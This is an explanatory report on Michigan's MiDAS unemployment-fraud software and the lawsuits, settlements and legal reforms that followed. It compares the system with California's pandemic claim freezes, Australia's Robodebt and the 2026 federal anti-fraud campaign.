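Claimants brought three main lawsuits over MiDAS, and none reached trial. *Zynda v. Arwood* ended in 2017 with an agreement that halted collection and committed the state to rechecking old cases. In *Cahoo v. SAS*, four people received $180,000 in 2024, all of it from contractors. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* went furthest. The Michigan Supreme Court held in that case that the state can owe damages for violating its own constitution, and about 3,200 people then shared a $20 million settlement. The legislature also banned fraud findings made by software alone, although the agency had already stopped making them.

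### Zynda and the halt to collection

The plaintiffs in *Zynda*, a federal suit, included the United Auto Workers union, the Detroit-based Sugar Law Center and several people accused of fraud. On January 11, 2017, a federal judge ordered the state to "suspend all collection activity" against thousands of workers, according to Bridge Michigan. The state settled three weeks later.

Jason Doss, a Ford worker, noticed no immediate change from the settlement. The UIA had been taking a quarter of his pay for nearly two years. It took $212.57 on January 17, $196.91 the following week and $196.36 on February 3, the day after the settlement. By then it had collected more than $14,000 from him.

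Under the settlement, the state stopped collecting from everyone with a fraud determination from the MiDAS period, as Hector (2017) reported in *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the other terms, none of which is compensation. The agency would review about 50,000 cases, send fraud determinations by mail as well as email, and not collect while a claimant was appealing one.

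The agency stressed that the agreement mostly put into writing what it had been doing since 2015. Even if so, a written agreement gives the other side something to enforce. In May 2025 the UAW agreed to drop a claim that the agency had broken an agreement, presumably the 2017 one, to investigate suspected fraud better, provided the agency took steps to comply (Ferguson, 2025, *UAW Drops Claim Over Frozen Unemployment Benefits*).

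### Two rulings on qualified immunity

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* wanted damages. Federal law generally doesn't let people sue a state for damages over a constitutional violation, so they sued three contractors and 19 members of the agency's staff.

Officials in that position can claim qualified immunity. To overcome it, a plaintiff must show that the official violated a constitutional right and that the right was clearly established at the time. The second requirement usually means that earlier cases had settled the question on similar facts. For example, the Supreme Court held in 1985 that a public employer must give a worker a hearing before firing her for cause, so a manager who skipped the hearing today would have a hard time claiming immunity. If no court has ruled on anything close, the official usually escapes liability even if the conduct was unlawful. A court can also grant immunity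 because the right was not clearly established, without deciding whether the official violated it.

The agency's staff first claimed immunity before either side had gathered evidence, when a court assumes that the complaint is true. The complaint alleged that MiDAS ended people's benefits as soon as it found fraud, with no notice or hearing beforehand. In 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, refused the staff immunity on the due process claim. *Goldberg* had required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments, and the court thought it made no difference that a computer had cut off the benefits. The plaintiffs' other constitutional claims failed, according to Justia's summary. The plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone singled them out, as an equal protection claim requires, and it was not clearly established that the Fourth Amendment applied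 to a case like this.

The court also warned the plaintiffs that they would eventually need evidence. In December 2020 Judge David Lawson refused to let the case proceed as a class action, partly because the claims depended heavily on what had happened to each person. A month later another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, tried to join the case and revive the class action. The courts turned her down because she had known about her claim for four years. Her lawyer admitted that he had been "willing to sit back" while others sued for everyone.

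That left four plaintiffs, and the only agency employees still being sued were two supervisors, Sharon Moffet-Massey and Stephen Geskey. Lawson had sent the claims against them to trial, but only over the wording of the questionnaires and notices. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit reversed him and gave both immunity.

By 2023, the evidence had changed the facts before the Sixth Circuit. Its opinion that year explains that none of the four plaintiffs had lost ongoing benefits because of MiDAS. The agency had accused them after their benefits ended, sent them questionnaires and notices, and given them 30 days to protest. It took their money, or refused them new benefits, only months or years later. *Goldberg* did not clearly cover that sequence, and the plaintiffs could not cite a case that did. The court did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution.

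The two rulings are therefore consistent. In 2019 the court held that officials should have known they could not cut off benefits without warning. In 2023 it held that the law was unclear about officials who sent a poor warning long before collecting a debt, but repeated that it would still rule against them on the original allegations. The 2023 result would have been the same if employees had done all the work by hand. The majority agreed that letting a program decide a claimant's intent made no sense.

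The dissenting judge thought the plaintiffs lost their property when the agency issued the determination, so the notice and hearing had to come before that. The majority thought they lost nothing until the finding became final, at least 30 days later. Patti Jo Cahoo's experience gives the dissent some support, because a debt of about $35,000 was on her credit report and pushed her toward bankruptcy. But immunity depended on whether earlier cases had made the timing of the loss clear, and the majority had the stronger argument on that question.

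Michelle Davison probably had the strongest claim, because the agency had not followed up on her returned mail as *Jones v. Flowers* requires. The majority acknowledged that this argument fared better than the others. But even if her right was clearly established, she may have had no defendant left to sue, because nobody had produced evidence that Moffet-Massey or Geskey was responsible for returned mail, and federal law does not make supervisors liable for what their staff did.

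### What the contractors paid

The immunity ruling did not cover the claims against FAST and CSG, which were still pending in 2023. SAS was no longer a defendant. The four plaintiffs dropped the suit in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). They received $180,000, an average of $45,000 each before any legal fees (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*).

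Lawyers for both companies said their clients would clearly have won at trial. FAST's lawyers also said the plaintiffs had conceded that FAST was not responsible for any of the harm. Witnesses had disagreed about FAST's role in writing the forms, and a trial might have settled the question.

The state had paid FAST more than $51 million since 2011, according to Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it*. Even if FAST paid the whole $180,000 settlement, that was less than 0.4% of what it had received from the state. A settlement that small is unlikely to make vendors more careful, and the case leaves open whether a company that builds such a system can be liable to the people it harms.

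### Bauserman and the state constitution

Grant Bauserman's case shows that the right to appeal did not always offer much protection. He collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014 after leaving a job at Eaton Aeroquip. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency accused him of fraud in December 2014 and billed him for $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, and the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency. In June 2015, the agency took his tax refund before it had properly reviewed his answer. In September, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money.

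Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency itself in the Michigan Court of Claims, which hears cases against the state. They relied on the state constitution's due process clause, so qualified immunity for individual officials was not at issue.

The case first went to the Michigan Supreme Court over whether the plaintiffs had sued in time. Claimants had six months to sue, and a lower court had ruled in 2017 that all three plaintiffs were too late. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the six months ran from the date the agency first took a person's property. Under that rule, Bauserman and Teddy Broe had sued in time, but the third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not. The ruling also excluded everyone whose first loss came before March 9, 2015, presumably six months before the suit began.

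The federal court used similar reasoning in 2023, but this time it helped the supervisors. Treating the seizure as the moment of loss had given Bauserman more time to sue. In Cahoo's case, it meant that the agency's notices had come before the loss.

The second trip to the Michigan Supreme Court was about whether the plaintiffs could get damages at all, because the state constitution guarantees due process without providing for compensation. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that they could. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that courts have the power and the duty to provide a remedy when the state violates someone's constitutional rights. A person can sue the state for damages except in two situations:

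- The constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing that right.
- Another branch has provided a remedy that the court considers adequate, meaning one at least as protective of the right as a lawsuit would be.

Neither exception applied. The due process clause does not assign enforcement to anyone else. Michigan's unemployment law lets claimants appeal decisions about their benefits, but these plaintiffs were suing over the way the agency had taken their property, and the law had no remedy for that. The majority also held that the state can be liable for its employees' actions even if they weren't following an official policy.

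Justice David Viviano, joined by Justice Brian Zahra, argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to sue for damages. In his view, courts can order the state to stop violating the constitution, but they make law when they create a claim for money. He also thought the majority's test gave legislators little guidance, since a remedy would count as adequate only if the court would have chosen it itself. Justice Elizabeth Clement objected more narrowly that the plaintiffs had not asked the court to replace the existing test for damages, which came from a 1987 opinion. She would have applied that test and found that they could not recover.

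Viviano's point about guidance has some force, because the majority did not fully agree among themselves. Justice Elizabeth Welch, who supplied one of the four votes, would have limited these suits to rights in the constitution's Declaration of Rights. She also wrote that an adequate remedy need not make a person whole, a standard that seems easier to meet than the majority's. The legislature could have tried to provide an adequate remedy. In December 2017 Governor Rick Snyder's administration was considering a state fund to compensate people who had been falsely accused, according to the Associated Press (2017). A generous enough fund might have persuaded the court that a remedy already existed.

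### Who got the $20 million

The 2022 ruling let the suit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. The state settled three months later for $20 million, which the legislature had set aside that September. Judge Douglas Shapiro of the Court of Claims gave final approval on January 29, 2024.

Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 workers could sue, but the 2019 deadline ruling had already excluded most of them. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the two sides identified 8,205 eligible people, and 3,206 of them filed claims. That is 39% of those eligible and about 8% of the 40,000.

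With interest, the fund had grown to nearly $21 million. After an estimated $6.6 million in lawyers' fees, plus other costs, $13.2 million remained for claimants, or about $4,100 each on average. The payments had three parts:

| Payment | Who received it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Economic award | All 3,206 | About $1,600 |
| Supplemental award | All 3,206 | $1,139 |
| Hardship award, for events such as eviction or bankruptcy | 969 people | $4,131 |

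MIRS put the average economic award at $1,923 and the total at $5 million, but 3,206 awards of that size would come to about $6.2 million. An average of $1,600 fits the $8.8 million that the settlement set aside for economic and supplemental awards, and it matches the figure in WGRD's *Thousands of Michigan Residents to Get $1,600 Checks*. At that average, someone without a hardship award would have received about $2,700, and someone with one nearly $6,900.

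Jennifer Lord, the claimants' lawyer, said that every eligible class member would get back more than the agency had seized. This seems true of the people who filed claims, but not of the 4,999 eligible people who didn't. A much larger number had their first loss too early to qualify. A hardship award of about $4,100 also seems low for someone who lost a home.

One person came to the final hearing to object. Nakeya Brown had driven from Florida, and she told Shapiro that the Internal Revenue Service first seized her refund in April 2015, after the cutoff. But an administrative law judge had ruled that she was ineligible for benefits because she had quit her job, which she denied. Shapiro apologized and said he had no power to change that ruling.

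In *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the Michigan Department of Attorney General said the payments would go out in the first quarter of 2024. The state's announcements describe only planned payments, so it is unclear how much of the money class members have received.

### What the legislature changed

On January 9, 2017, Snyder signed a ban on automatic fraud findings, the Associated Press reported. The agency had already stopped making these findings on its own in August 2015, and the ban made that change permanent. A less noticed clause in the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) bars the agency from using prorated quarterly wages to reduce benefits. That rule would have protected the cook in the earlier example.

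A second set of laws followed in December 2017. The Michigan Legislature's *2017 PA 0231* (2017) bars the agency from finding fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". It also requires an employee or agent to examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. The review requirement matters because a MiDAS finding usually rested on a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire, which was arguably more than a discrepancy alone. How well the rule works will depend on how carefully employees examine the facts. The agency later withdrew 44% of the unappealed MiDAS findings in which an investigator had taken part.

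The same act requires the agency to waive some honest overpayments, for instance when the claimant's household is poor or the agency made a clerical error. It also limits deductions from future benefits to half of each payment. Neither protection applies to fraud, so a wrong fraud finding can still be very expensive for the claimant.

Penalties fell starting in July 2018. According to MichiganVotes' *2017 House Bill 5166 / Public Act 226* (2017), the bill as introduced allowed a penalty of up to 50% more than the amount obtained for a second offense and up to four times the amount for identity theft. At the later 100% rate for a first offense, Cahoo would still have owed more than $14,000.

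### Collecting during an appeal, again

Bauserman lost his tax refund while his protest was still pending with the agency. In the 2017 *Zynda* agreement, the agency said it would keep delaying collection while an appeal of a fraud determination was pending. In January 2022, other claimants sued over much the same practice in *Saunders v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, alleging that the agency had demanded repayment of pandemic-era benefits before deciding whether they had appealed at all or had done so on time.

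Judge Brock Swartzle of the Court of Claims ordered the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to stop collecting from people who had appealed on time. In May 2025 he approved a $55 million settlement covering more than 23,000 workers, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). He also lifted his order, so the agency could collect again, but the settlement requires it to wait until a claimant has used up her appeals and had a chance to ask for a waiver.

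The agency may not have broken its 2017 promise, because that promise covered fraud determinations and *Saunders* was about overpayments more generally. But promising to stop collecting from one group during their appeals could easily have prompted it to check whether it was collecting from others during theirs.

### How long the remedies took

| Who | Harm | Correction | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
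| Grant Bauserman | Refund taken, June 2015 | Finding withdrawn, September 2015 | Settlement approved, January 2024 |
| Michelle Davison | Fraud finding, January 2015 | Appeal won, May 2017 | Contractors settled, January 2024 |
| People who had not appealed | Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Review finished, August 2017 | None for most |
| *Saunders* claimants | Demands over claims filed from March 2020 | Collection paused, 2022 | Settlement approved, May 2025 |

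MiDAS could prepare a debt for collection in 40 days. Bauserman waited more than eight and a half years after the seizure for a court to approve his compensation, even though the agency had admitted its mistake within four months. Much of the delay came from arguments about whether he had sued in time and whether Michigan law allowed damages, which the courts had to settle before the facts could be tried.

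The agency's own review was much quicker than the lawsuits and reached far more people. It still took two to four years from the findings, and it began only after the Department of Labor threatened to withhold federal money.

### The replacement of MiDAS

After August 2015, Michigan kept using MiDAS for everything except automatic fraud findings. The system continued to make mistakes, some in claimants' favor. The Michigan Star reported that a later state audit found the agency had undercounted fraud penalties by at least 49.4% because it had not fixed programming problems in MiDAS.

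In November 2022 the agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a new system (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). It planned to spend $78 million and have the system fully working in 2025 (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The state sent Deloitte a corrective action plan in December 2023, seven months after work began, according to *UIA Replacement Project*, a presentation to state legislators (Clark and Gleason, 2025). The presentation's independent progress report is copyrighted by CSG, which had helped plan MiDAS and was apparently now checking its replacement.

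The tax functions of the new system, MiUI, went live in 2026. The benefit functions followed on November 9, 13 years after MiDAS started. MiUI then took over fully and the old claimant accounts went permanently offline (Daily Press, *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI*, 2026). State officials want to automate routine work so that staff have more time for complex claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). The agency says that MiUI has strong anti-fraud features, but it is unclear how they flag a claim or how often they are wrong.

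The change has already created one source of false flags. Claimants now certify weekly instead of every two weeks, and the old system was down for a time during the switch, so some may get notices that they certified late. The UIA has asked them to answer any questionnaire they receive. It says it will review each case individually and expects to find that most of these claimants certified on time or had a good reason for the delay.

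## Did other unemployment systems make the same mistakes?

Other states repeated some of Michigan's mistakes, but mostly by stopping payments without issuing fraud findings. During the pandemic, California froze 1.1 million claims without warning, and at least 600,000 of them were legitimate. States were also facing theft on a scale that Michigan had not faced with MiDAS in 2013, so they had much better reasons for strict checks.

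### The pandemic fraud

The Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud took 11% to 15% of benefits nationwide between April 2020 and May 2023. Michigan may have lost a larger share. Deloitte estimated in 2021 that the state had paid $2.8 billion on claims that likely came from imposters and $5.7 billion on claims that likely involved intentional misrepresentation, Bridge Michigan reported. The $8.5 billion total is about 21% of the $40 billion the agency paid out during the pandemic. The $5.7 billion is less certain, because misrepresentation depends on what a real claimant knew, and Michigan had a poor record of inferring that.

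Much of the imposter fraud came early, while Michigan's safeguards were down. A programming error between April 5 and May 19, 2020, let people file a claim, certify and receive a first payment on the same day, before the screening software had checked anything, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a reply to state auditors. In late March the agency had also moved its whole investigations division to other work. Bridge Michigan, reporting on an earlier audit, wrote that the agency removed fraud controls to process the flood of claims faster, which makes the lapse sound less accidental.

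The agency also told the auditors that more than 99.54% of the imposter fraud happened in the pandemic's first 90 days, and that such fraud made up 0.46% of benefits paid in the year from October 2020. These percentages add up to exactly 100, so the agency may have derived one from the other by mistake. Even so, the fraud probably did come in a short, very large surge.

In California, thieves mostly targeted temporary federal programs, which lacked the basic safeguards of the state's regular program. The figures below are the state administration's estimates of suspected or confirmed fraud, from *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature.

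| Program | Benefits paid | Estimated fraud | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary federal benefits | $146 billion | $18.7 billion | 13% |
| Regular state benefits | $35 billion | $1.3 billion | 4% |

The analysts thought that even the $1.3 billion was too high. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had counted a state claim as fraud if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. Many of these workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, and others may have given up after failing to get their documents through. The analysts estimated that the figure could be as low as $100 million, or 0.3%. Like MiDAS, EDD had treated silence as evidence of fraud, but its error inflated a statistic rather than creating a debt.

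### Why stolen identities need different flags

MiDAS compared two records about a person who had drawn benefits herself, and the agency could have settled most mismatches by asking her when she had worked. But when a thief files in a real worker's name, the worker's genuine wage records may support the claim, and a questionnaire sent to the contact details on the claim goes to the thief.

The agency therefore has to check whether the person who filed the claim is the person named on it. The useful signals come from how the claim was filed, such as a bank account that appears on dozens of other claims, an internet address shared by many applications, or a phone number that another state has linked to fraud.

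These checks also have to come before the first payment, because an imposter takes a few payments and disappears. By late 2023, Michigan had recovered $90.6 million with the help of banks, about 3% of the estimated imposter losses. State auditors found that investigators had not tried to identify who filed the fraudulent claim in 70% of the cases sampled, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*. The agency replied that such efforts often failed because international criminal rings were involved.

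MiDAS left people with debts, usually after they had found work, whereas a wrong identity flag stops payments to someone who has just lost a paycheck. The flag should be easier to correct than a MiDAS fraud finding, because nobody has to judge what the claimant intended, but only if someone looks at her documents.

Very small discrepancies can also trigger the flags. In California, a worker could fail the automated check by giving a middle initial when her driver's license had the full name. Partly because of this strictness, EDD sent about 40% of applications to staff for manual processing. The analysts estimated that fraud was probably less than 1% of claims in the regular program. Even if every fraudulent claim went to staff, about 39 of every 40 applicants in that group would be honest.

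Australia's Robodebt scheme is the closest parallel to the income spreading that caused so many of Michigan's wage mismatches. From 2016, the year after Michigan stopped its automatic findings, the scheme divided welfare recipients' annual incomes from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the averages with what people had reported. Those who could not explain the difference received a bill. Averaging over a year can mislead even more than averaging over a quarter. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and drew benefits in the second would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that an average alone could not establish a debt. It later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts. The royal commission that investigated the scheme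 called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

### California's 1.1 million frozen claims

In December 2020, EDD hired a consultant to screen nearly 10 million pandemic claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million of them, and EDD stopped payment without telling the workers first. Workers had to prove their identity through a new online service to be paid again, and EDD would close the accounts of anyone who didn't.

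EDD eventually confirmed that more than 600,000 of the claims were legitimate, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022), a summary for legislators. The workers who filed them went several weeks without benefits.

The two numbers set an upper limit on the screen's precision, the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent. If all of the other 500,000 were fraudulent, precision was 500,000 ÷ 1,100,000, or about 45%. It was probably lower, because the 500,000 include everyone who did not finish the identity check, whatever the reason. If half of them were honest people who had found work, used up their benefits or given up, precision was about 23%.

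The same numbers imply a false-positive rate of at least 6.3%. If the screen caught every fraudulent claim and all 500,000 unverified claims were fraudulent, it flagged 600,000 of about 9.5 million honest claims. The rate would be higher if any of the 500,000 were honest or if the screen missed any fraud. A consultant could have said that the screen cleared almost 94% of honest claims, even though most of the people it flagged were honest.

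At California's average benefit of $330 a week, a three-week delay for 600,000 people would hold up about $594 million in payments. This is a rough estimate because the federal programs paid different amounts and "several weeks" may mean more than three.

The Legislative Analyst's Office thought EDD should have warned people and given them 30 days to prove their identity before it cut off payments. That would have protected honest claimants, but EDD would also have paid thieves for another month. If all 500,000 unverified claims were fraudulent and still active, four more weeks would have cost about $660 million, most of it unrecoverable. Many of the claims were probably inactive or legitimate, so the cost would have been smaller. A warning of about a week seems like a better compromise, and it would have been closer to the federal deadline for resolving issues on claims already in payment.

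### Disqualified for unopened mail

California's larger failure was in handling documents. During the pandemic EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because it had not received or processed information it had asked for, almost always proof of identity. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers to the call centers reached staff. Some of the people EDD disqualified may have sent replies that were sitting in those offices. Michigan had treated Nathan Gazza in much the same way when MiDAS could not read his fax.

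About 200,000 people appealed, and the state's appeals board overturned EDD's action in 78% of cases. That rate can't be extended to all 3.4 million, because thieves had little reason to appeal and the people who did were probably much more honest than the rest. But the overturned cases alone amount to about 156,000 wrong disqualifications, and some other eligible workers probably never appealed.

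EDD did not tell the legislature the scale of this. A 2020 law required weekly reports on the number of workers found ineligible. EDD reported 705,000 denials and disqualifications up to June 2021, but it had disqualified 3.4 million claims on procedural grounds alone. It told the analysts that it had read "found ineligible" to exclude people who had only broken a procedural rule, although those people went unpaid too.

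California also did badly on ordinary denials. Between 2019 and 2021, judges overturned more than half of the decisions that California workers appealed, compared with less than a quarter in other states. The analysts estimated that improper denials probably left $500 million to $1 billion in benefits unpaid each year. They blamed the program's design, in which employers pay for the benefits and want to limit them, the federal government presses states to avoid wrong payments, and the state's trust fund is chronically short of money.

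These incentives are plausible, but the first two exist in every state, so they can't explain why California's denials were overturned twice as often as other states'. The weak trust fund is more specific to California, and the department's culture may have been too. A review team that the governor appointed in 2020 found that staff often told stories about fraud to explain why they could not act quickly on the backlog. It also concluded that EDD's anti-fraud measures delayed payments to all claimants without preventing fraud.

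### A hold is a denial with nothing to appeal

California told most of its 1.1 million claimants to prove their identity. A claimant whose claim is on hold may not get even that instruction. Until the agency issues a decision, it does not have to put its suspicion in writing, and a judge has nothing to review.

Suppose the warehouse worker applies, a check finds her phone number on an old list of suspicious contacts, and the agency stops her first payment. Her online account shows the claim as pending. After eight weeks she is short $3,712, at the average benefit of $464 a week. A wrong denial in the third week may have been better for her than the hold, because she could have appealed by now and might already have won.

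| | Wrong denial | Unresolved hold |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Required | Often none |
| Hearing before a judge | Yes, if she appeals in time | Not until the agency decides |
| Time limit | States should decide 60% of first appeals within 30 days | A short deadline if she is already receiving benefits, but none for her own claim if she is new |
| Visible in statistics | Yes, in appeals and reversals | Mostly not |

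The problem in the last row makes holds hard to study. The federal goal for prompt payment applies only to first payments that a state makes, so a claim the state never pays doesn't count against it. Appeal statistics leave out people who had no decision to appeal. The federal program that samples claims for accuracy covers paid and denied claims, so it probably misses claims on hold, which are neither.

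Michigan shows how large the hidden group can get. On December 8, 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payment in nearly 80% of them, or roughly 640,000 cases. These figures come from a state audit, as reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, which is published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. But the same story reports that the agency had opened 2.1 million fraud investigations since January 2020 and closed 72.7% of them, which would leave only about 573,000 open. The 800,000 figure probably includes older cases or is based on a different way of counting.

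One could read the 640,000 as a success, because organized thieves filed huge numbers of claims in Michigan and those claims should go unpaid. Most of the open cases were probably about identity, since the agency opened only 14,899 investigations into unreported pay or work in 2022. The agency also reported paying imposters just $6,537 that year, out of about $628 million in benefits, though that figure can include only the imposters it knew about.

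The audit figures do not show how many of the unpaid claims were honest. If only 5% of the 640,000 were, about 32,000 people had been refused benefits without a decision, some of them perhaps for two years. The agency hired nearly 50 temporary staff to help with the backlog. If each of them closed 20 cases a day, they would need about two and a half years to close them all. The agency was also closing some cases through rules in MiDAS, which is faster, but an honest claimant whose case is closed this way without a decision can remain unpaid.

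Michigan's same-day payments in spring 2020 were a costly mistake, so states are justified in holding new claims that show strong signs of identity theft. These holds do harm when states leave them unresolved. If states had to issue a written decision after a few weeks, claimants could at least challenge it, even if it was wrong.

### When states share their suspicions

NASWA's Integrity Data Hub looks for claims by the same person in several states and checks claims against alerts that states have filed about suspicious details. It now also compares new employer registrations with records of fictitious employers, because some thieves invent a company and then claim benefits as its laid-off staff. In Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 14-26, the Department strongly encouraged states to submit all their claims data and to file an alert whenever they suspect fraud.

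Sharing makes sense because the same gang can file in many states, and the Department has warned that fraud moves to whichever state has the weakest checks. But a wrong or outdated alert can also spread between states. If the warehouse worker buys a cheap new phone after losing her job, the number's previous owner may have used it on a fraudulent claim in another state. Every state that checks the hub could then flag her. Several matches look like strong evidence, but they may all come from one alert.

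The federal rules on cross-matches solve this problem if states follow them, because they require a state to check with the claimant or her employer rather than rely only on another database that may contain the same stale number. But this takes staff time, which is what states lack most during a surge of claims.

New Jersey's recent experience suggests how many accounts a state may have to check. According to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2026), investigators trying to recover pandemic money gave the state nearly 220,000 suspicious accounts to review. In June the Inspector General, Anthony D'Esposito, referred to the state's "53,000 fraudulent accounts". If both figures come from the same list and the review was complete, 24% of the suspicious accounts were fraudulent. The review may well have been unfinished, so the share could rise. These figures don't justify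 treating all 220,000 accounts as fraudulent or assuming that the other 167,000 belong to honest people.

### The federal campaign of 2026

In fiscal year 2026, the Department of Labor began sending "strike teams" to states with poor records. One went to California in February (Konnath 2026, *DOL To Investigate Calif. Unemployment Insurance Program*) and another to New Jersey in April. On June 17, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling wrote to 53 state and territorial governors, demanding immediate action against fraud. The department said it was ready to withhold administrative funds from states "for the first time in history" (U.S. Department of Labor, *US Department of Labor demands immediate action from governors on unemployment insurance*).

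According to a NOTUS story carried by Spotlight PA (2026), several states said they didn't know much about the directive, and the Department had singled out six states run by Democratic governors. California Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied that the state does better than others on fraud, and blamed the first Trump administration for lax rules during the pandemic. Governor Tony Evers of Wisconsin accused the Department of using misleading data. According to the State of Wisconsin's *Gov. Evers Slams Trump Administration for Using Misleading Data* (2026), auditors had examined the state's program nine times in three years and found no fraud that the state had missed.

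Some of the Department's evidence is weaker than it looks. It blamed California's federal debt of more than $20 billion on "fraud, improper payments, and mismanagement". The debt covers only regular state benefits, because the federal government paid for the temporary programs. California's own estimate of pandemic fraud in regular benefits was $1.3 billion, which is at most 7% of the debt, and the Legislative Analyst's Office thought even that was too high. Later fraud and other improper payments would raise that share. But the office had a simpler explanation, that the state's taxes and benefits don't allow the fund to save enough in good years to get through a recession.

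The Department's announcements also tend to group fraud with error. In fiscal year 2025, six large states made more than $2.6 billion in improper payments, of which over $1.2 billion was fraudulent, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2026). These states pay out nearly $19 billion a year, so fraud was about 6% of benefits and less than half of improper payments.

On July 13 the U.S. Department of Labor and its Inspector General sent a joint team to New York. *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Deploys Joint Strike Team* (2026) reported that the state made more than $750 million in improper payments in 2025, including $507 million in fraud, and was losing nearly $2 million a day in total. Fraud alone comes to about $1.4 million a day. The team is to find, stop and recover fraudulent payments, support data analysis and pursue criminal cases. Its announced tasks do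 not include finding claimants whom the state had wrongly flagged.

### What the campaign asks about false positives

The Department's model standards, issued the same month, give states more detailed guidance. Most move checks ahead of the first payment. This is the right lesson from 2020, and it avoids searching years-old claims as MiDAS did, but each check will block some honest claimants.

| What the Department asks states to do | How an honest claimant could get stuck |
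|---|---|
| Verify every claimant's identity before any payment | Her application has a middle initial and her license has the full name. |
| Compare her contact and bank details with those linked to fraud in any state | She has moved into an apartment that a thief once used as a mailing address. |
| Resolve any difference with the employer's account of why the job ended before paying | Her former manager calls the layoff a resignation. |
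| Check her past wages against official records, and settle differences before payment where possible | Her employer filed last quarter's wages late. |

California has already tried something like confirming every separation with employers. EDD mailed a notice to every employer a claimant had worked for in the past 18 months, marked "ACTION REQUIRED" and warning of higher taxes or penalties for not responding. Employers who had no dispute may have answered anyway, and a response led to interviews that could delay payment by months. The analysts wanted EDD to reword the notice so that only employers with a real dispute would reply. A state that now tries to confirm every separation could easily cause the same delays, although the electronic exchanges with employers that the Department recommends should be faster than mail.

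In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 10-26* (2026) announced improved identity checks through Login.gov, the federal government's shared sign-in service, with money to cover states' costs of taking part. The Department has since asked Congress for more money. Sonderling told senators that the aim was to ensure that "not a single dollar goes out" that shouldn't, according to FedScoop (2026). No agency can reach that goal without also stopping a very large number of honest claims. The California analysts made the same point in 2022, warning that a program with no fraud or overpayments at all would need "onerous eligibility standards" and would frustrate applicants.

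The standards do contain some protection. States should assess a claim's eligibility as a whole and review more cases for quality than the federal minimum. The Department has also threatened to withhold money from states whose general performance stays poor, which could include states that pay late. On paper, then, a state that responds to the fraud campaign by holding every claim could also be penalized. But in 2022, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, there were no penalties for missing federal performance targets.

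The Department does not ask states for a count of mistakes. Its September guidance highlights three goals: 87% of first payments on time, detection of at least 57.5% of the overpayments that states could find and recover, and prompt decisions on employers' tax status. None of these would show how many flagged claimants were honest. States must also keep their anti-fraud plans secret because the plans describe their controls. The rule is sensible, since thieves would read the plans, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing what a state does with its flags. A state could still publish how many claims it held, how many of those it later paid and how long those claimants waited, without helping thieves.

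The threat could make holds worse, because administrative funds pay for the staff who review flags. A state that lost that money would have fewer people to clear honest claimants. In 2025 the Department canceled about $29 million that Wisconsin was using to modernize its unemployment software, part of $675 million in grants it ended across more than 30 states and territories. The Wisconsin project was supposed to reduce fraud and pay people faster.

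## Does a human reviewer catch a wrong flag?

Human reviewers catch some wrong flags, but not reliably. Michigan's agency later withdrew 44% of the unappealed fraud findings in which an investigator had taken part, compared with 85% of those the computer had made alone. Having a person involved seems to have helped.

It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the investigators. Cases did not go to staff at random, and the agency did not explain why MiDAS referred some to them and decided others itself. If MiDAS tended to refer cases in which the claimant had answered or the employer had sent details, those findings would have been more reliable no matter who made them.

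### What the staff in Michigan did

FAST and CSG, two of the companies that worked on MiDAS, argued in court that human examiners had decided the cases of at least four of the five plaintiffs. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reviewed the files in a December 2020 opinion. In the agency's records, "batch" marks a step that the software took by itself.

| Claimant | What a person did | What "batch" did |
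|---|---|---|
| Patti Jo Cahoo | An examiner reviewed her file and opened the fraud case. | Unclear, because the agency's witness had not seen the screen that records it |
| Kristen Mendyk | An employee opened three cases. | Closed them within seconds, at night |
| Khadija Cole | Employees opened both cases. | Closed them within seconds |
| Hyon Pak | An employee typed in answers he had written by hand two years earlier and opened the cases. | Closed them about four hours later |
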